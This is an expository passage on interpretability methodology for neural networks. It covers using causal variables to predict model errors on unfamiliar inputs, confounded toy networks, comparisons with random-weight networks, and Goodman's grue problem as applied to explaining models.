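New objects are not always such a hard test. In the hierarchical equality task, almost every object in the test set is new, yet flexible maps did well on perceptrons with random weights. The objects in that task are lists of random numbers. A map can treat a new list like similar lists in its training data, whereas the activations for one name may be of little use in predicting those for another. The parasite feature that linked a sentence's topic to its sentiment also worked on words absent from its training data. Success on new objects is therefore evidence against simple memorisation, but it doesn't rule out a spurious variable.

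### Predicting when a model will be wrong

A harder test is to use a variable to predict when a model will make mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They started with variables that seemed to explain the model's right answers on familiar inputs, and tested whether these variables could also predict which of its answers to unfamiliar inputs were right.

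The researchers used five tasks. There was already a good account of how language models perform two of them: indirect object identification and PriceTag (whether a price lies between two others). There were only partial accounts for the other three: RAVEL (factual knowledge), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and UnlearnHP (whether a model follows instructions). For each task, the researchers changed the inputs in two ways, for example by adding typing errors or translating the text.

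Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether a variable from an unfamiliar input has its usual effect in familiar ones. Suppose the model reads an unfamiliar sentence and answers with the first name introduced. The researchers take the part of its activations that represents name order and patch it into several familiar sentences whose answers they have already checked. If the model then gives the first name in those sentences, its original answer probably came from the usual mechanism, and they predict that the answer is right. If the patch has other effects, they predict a mistake.

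In symbols, let V be the variable, Y the output and B everything else in the activations. The method estimates how strongly V determines Y by averaging over the backgrounds that the familiar sentences provide:

P(Y | V) = the average over B of P(Y | V, B).

Huang and colleagues also tried value probing, which trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value and treats an uncertain reading as a sign of error. They compared these methods with the model's confidence (the probability it gives its answer) and with linear probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Some of these probes used the activations at the last position of the prompt, a common choice that requires no knowledge of the mechanism, and others used the causal variables.

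The table gives results for one change to each task. Each score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of several versions.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last position | Probe on causal variables | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
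| Indirect objects, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. On familiar inputs its advantage was much smaller, and on some tasks it had none. On ordinary PriceTag questions, a probe at the last position scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, but the probe's score fell to 0.63 when the currency sign changed. Many features of the activations correlate with correct answers on familiar inputs. Far fewer do when the inputs change, and those that do tend to affect the answer under intervention.

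This is good evidence that intervening on a network reveals something useful for prediction, but weaker evidence about how to choose between sets of variables that all pass intervention tests. Huang and colleagues took their algorithms from earlier work and used distributed alignment search to locate the variables. They compared these variables with features chosen for other reasons, but not with the variables of a rival algorithm or those a flexible map would find.

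They found that some variables in early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy but were poor at predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily, whether or not its final answer is right. Of two representations of a variable with similar interchange intervention accuracy, they would prefer the one that better predicts mistakes. That makes sense if the goal is to predict mistakes, but a network may still rely on a variable that it never gets wrong. For example, a person who always adds the units correctly but often forgets to carry still uses the sum of the units.

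The method might also give us a reason to prefer M to M*, which Woodward's criteria did not clearly provide. The two circuits give the same output on every input, so we can't tell them apart by output alone, even on new inputs. But suppose a network normally works like M and, on some unfamiliar input, reaches its answer in another way. Because D2 holds the final answer, patching its value from the unfamiliar input into a familiar run should make the network repeat the answer it gave on the unfamiliar input, however it reached that answer. Patching B1 and B2 separately would be more informative, because they might no longer have the effects that M predicts. Nobody has tested this, and it would help only with networks that already have usable representations of B1 and B2.

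### Two inputs that always agree

Choosing inputs that separate the candidates matters more than having many inputs. For example, a tiny network has inputs X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3. X1 therefore causes the output, and X2 has no effect on it because nothing depends on X4. If the two inputs always agree, only (0,0) and (1,1) occur.

A researcher proposes an algorithm with three variables in a row, in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. They correctly match Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, but they match Y1 to X2 instead of X1. The table compares what the algorithm predicts for Y1, Y2 and Y3 with the values of X2, X3 and X5 in the network:

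| Input and intervention | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0,0), middle variable set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1,1), none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1,1), middle variable set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1,0), none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

The first four rows agree, and so do the two remaining cases, which set the middle variable to the value it already has. So the algorithm passes every test on the permitted inputs, even though it represents the wrong input variable as the cause. The error shows up only in the last row. An interventionist would normally find it by changing X2 alone, but the researcher has excluded the input this would produce.

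We usually want to know how a network computes its output partly so that we can predict what it will do on new inputs. If we discover that a network adds its two inputs, we can predict its answer for numbers nobody has tried. One could object that the algorithm in which X2 causes the output is valid as long as the inputs agree, since it makes no mistakes there. But someone who believes that X2 causes the output will predict 0 for the input (1,0), and the network will output 1.

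If we restricted the algorithm to cases where X1 equals X2, all its predictions would be right, but X2 still wouldn't be a cause. Tracing the wiring would show that X2 has no connection to the output, even if nobody ever tried an input where X1 and X2 differ. Explanations limited to typical inputs are still often useful, because networks can learn methods that work nearly all the time and fail in unusual cases.

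The same problem arises with real text if sentiment and topic always change together. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one magnetised and the other not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but holding a magnet near them does. Similarly, a million more texts in which sentiment and topic change together would not distinguish the two variables.

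### Comparison with random networks

Researchers can also check how well an explanation would score if there were nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

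Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose a safeguard against similar results in neural networks. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many networks of the same design with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the trained network beats all 20. If one random network does as well, p rises to about 0.095.

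The team tried this on three probing tasks. In one, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of the language model BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the later layers came closer. Beating chance was therefore poor evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment in training. It may still have learned something, since a test with 20 comparisons can easily miss a modest difference.

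When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significant. In the third task, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. For comparison, the researchers kept the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token, and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone contained some geographical information, and the trained model clearly outperformed this partly randomised model only in its final layers. If the researchers had used completely random models instead, they might have credited those layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

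None of these experiments used interchange interventions, but the same test would work for interchange interventions too. If 20 random Pythia models all matched the algorithm for indirect object identification as well as the trained model did, p would be 1. This might happen with shared names. With new names, the trained model might well pass, though Sutter and colleagues did not calculate a p-value.

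Méloux and colleagues call avoiding such false discoveries "a very low bar". If an explanation passes, training made some difference to its score, but the network may still not use the proposed variable. They also recommend comparing an explanation with other meaningful hypotheses about the computation. Sutter and colleagues trained perceptrons to use a chosen algorithm, which allows such a comparison with a rival algorithm. Orthogonal maps passed this harder test, but flexible maps failed because they matched the rival algorithm almost as well as the chosen one, even on new inputs.

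In the more general framework that Méloux and colleagues propose, a researcher specifies which questions an explanation should answer and how often each matters, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure an error. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error,

L(e) = the average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q),

where D measures the error. More than one explanation may have the lowest average.

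For the tiny network with two inputs, suppose the questions are only about its output and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the inputs always agree, the explanation that names X1 as the cause and the one that names X2 both have an average error of 0. If the inputs disagree in a tenth of the questions, the explanation that names X2 has an average error of 0.1, and the one that names X1 still has 0. Once the researcher has chosen the questions, it is a matter of fact whether one explanation is better, but the answer depends on which questions the researcher chose.

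### What makes new inputs the same kind

A variable can't fairly be expected to work on every possible input, so someone has to decide which inputs it should cover. Huang and colleagues tried to change only things irrelevant to the task, such as the currency sign in the PriceTag questions. This is reasonable if all the prices are in the same currency. But if the item's price were in lira and the limits in dollars, the sign would matter. So we have to understand the task before we can say which changes leave it the same.

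A change that is irrelevant to the task may still affect the network. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate. For example, rephrasing the sentences about indirect objects lowered its accuracy from 98 to 71 per cent, even though the researchers considered them the same kind of sentence.

This makes it harder to interpret a failure. If patching a variable no longer works on rephrased sentences, the researchers may have chosen the wrong variable, or the network may have stopped using the right one. Huang and colleagues rely on the second interpretation when they keep the variable and predict that the network will make a mistake. That interpretation is more convincing when the network does make mistakes on those sentences. If it still answers correctly, it either has another method for them or never used the variable.

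Part of this difficulty is Goodman's problem of grue. We could define a variable that records the order of the names correctly for every name in the training set and reverses it for all others. It would fit the training data perfectly. Testing it on new names would probably refute it, but we could then define a variable that reverses the order only for names that nobody has tested yet. However many tests we run, some variable of this kind will fit all the results.

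The problem is smaller for a neural network, however, because researchers can inspect the whole mechanism. If they suspect that a network will treat a particular name differently, they can run it on that name and intervene on any activation. A network that switched its method for certain names would also need something in its weights to distinguish those names. For any explanation that passes a finite number of tests, we can imagine another network that behaves the same way in all of them and differently on one further input. But that network would usually have different weights, and researchers know the weights of the one they are studying.

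Goodman's example is a poor guide to networks in one respect. Training a network on a name changes its weights and can change how it handles that name, whereas observing an emerald doesn't affect its colour. If a network has memorised answers for familiar names and guesses for the rest, a variable that distinguishes the two groups describes it better than one that treats all names alike. We would be wrong to reject that variable in advance just because it resembles grue. A follower of Lewis could reply that the physical difference between memorised and unfamiliar names makes the distinction natural enough. But we would learn about that difference from the weights and experiments on the network, without first knowing which properties are natural.

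Researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model might receive, and they can't yet read most of its mechanism from its weights. They therefore have to assume that it will treat untested inputs like the tested ones they resemble. This is ordinary inductive reasoning, and testing more inputs of a familiar kind does little to make it more reliable. It becomes more reliable when researchers know which differences between inputs the model responds to and test each difference separately.
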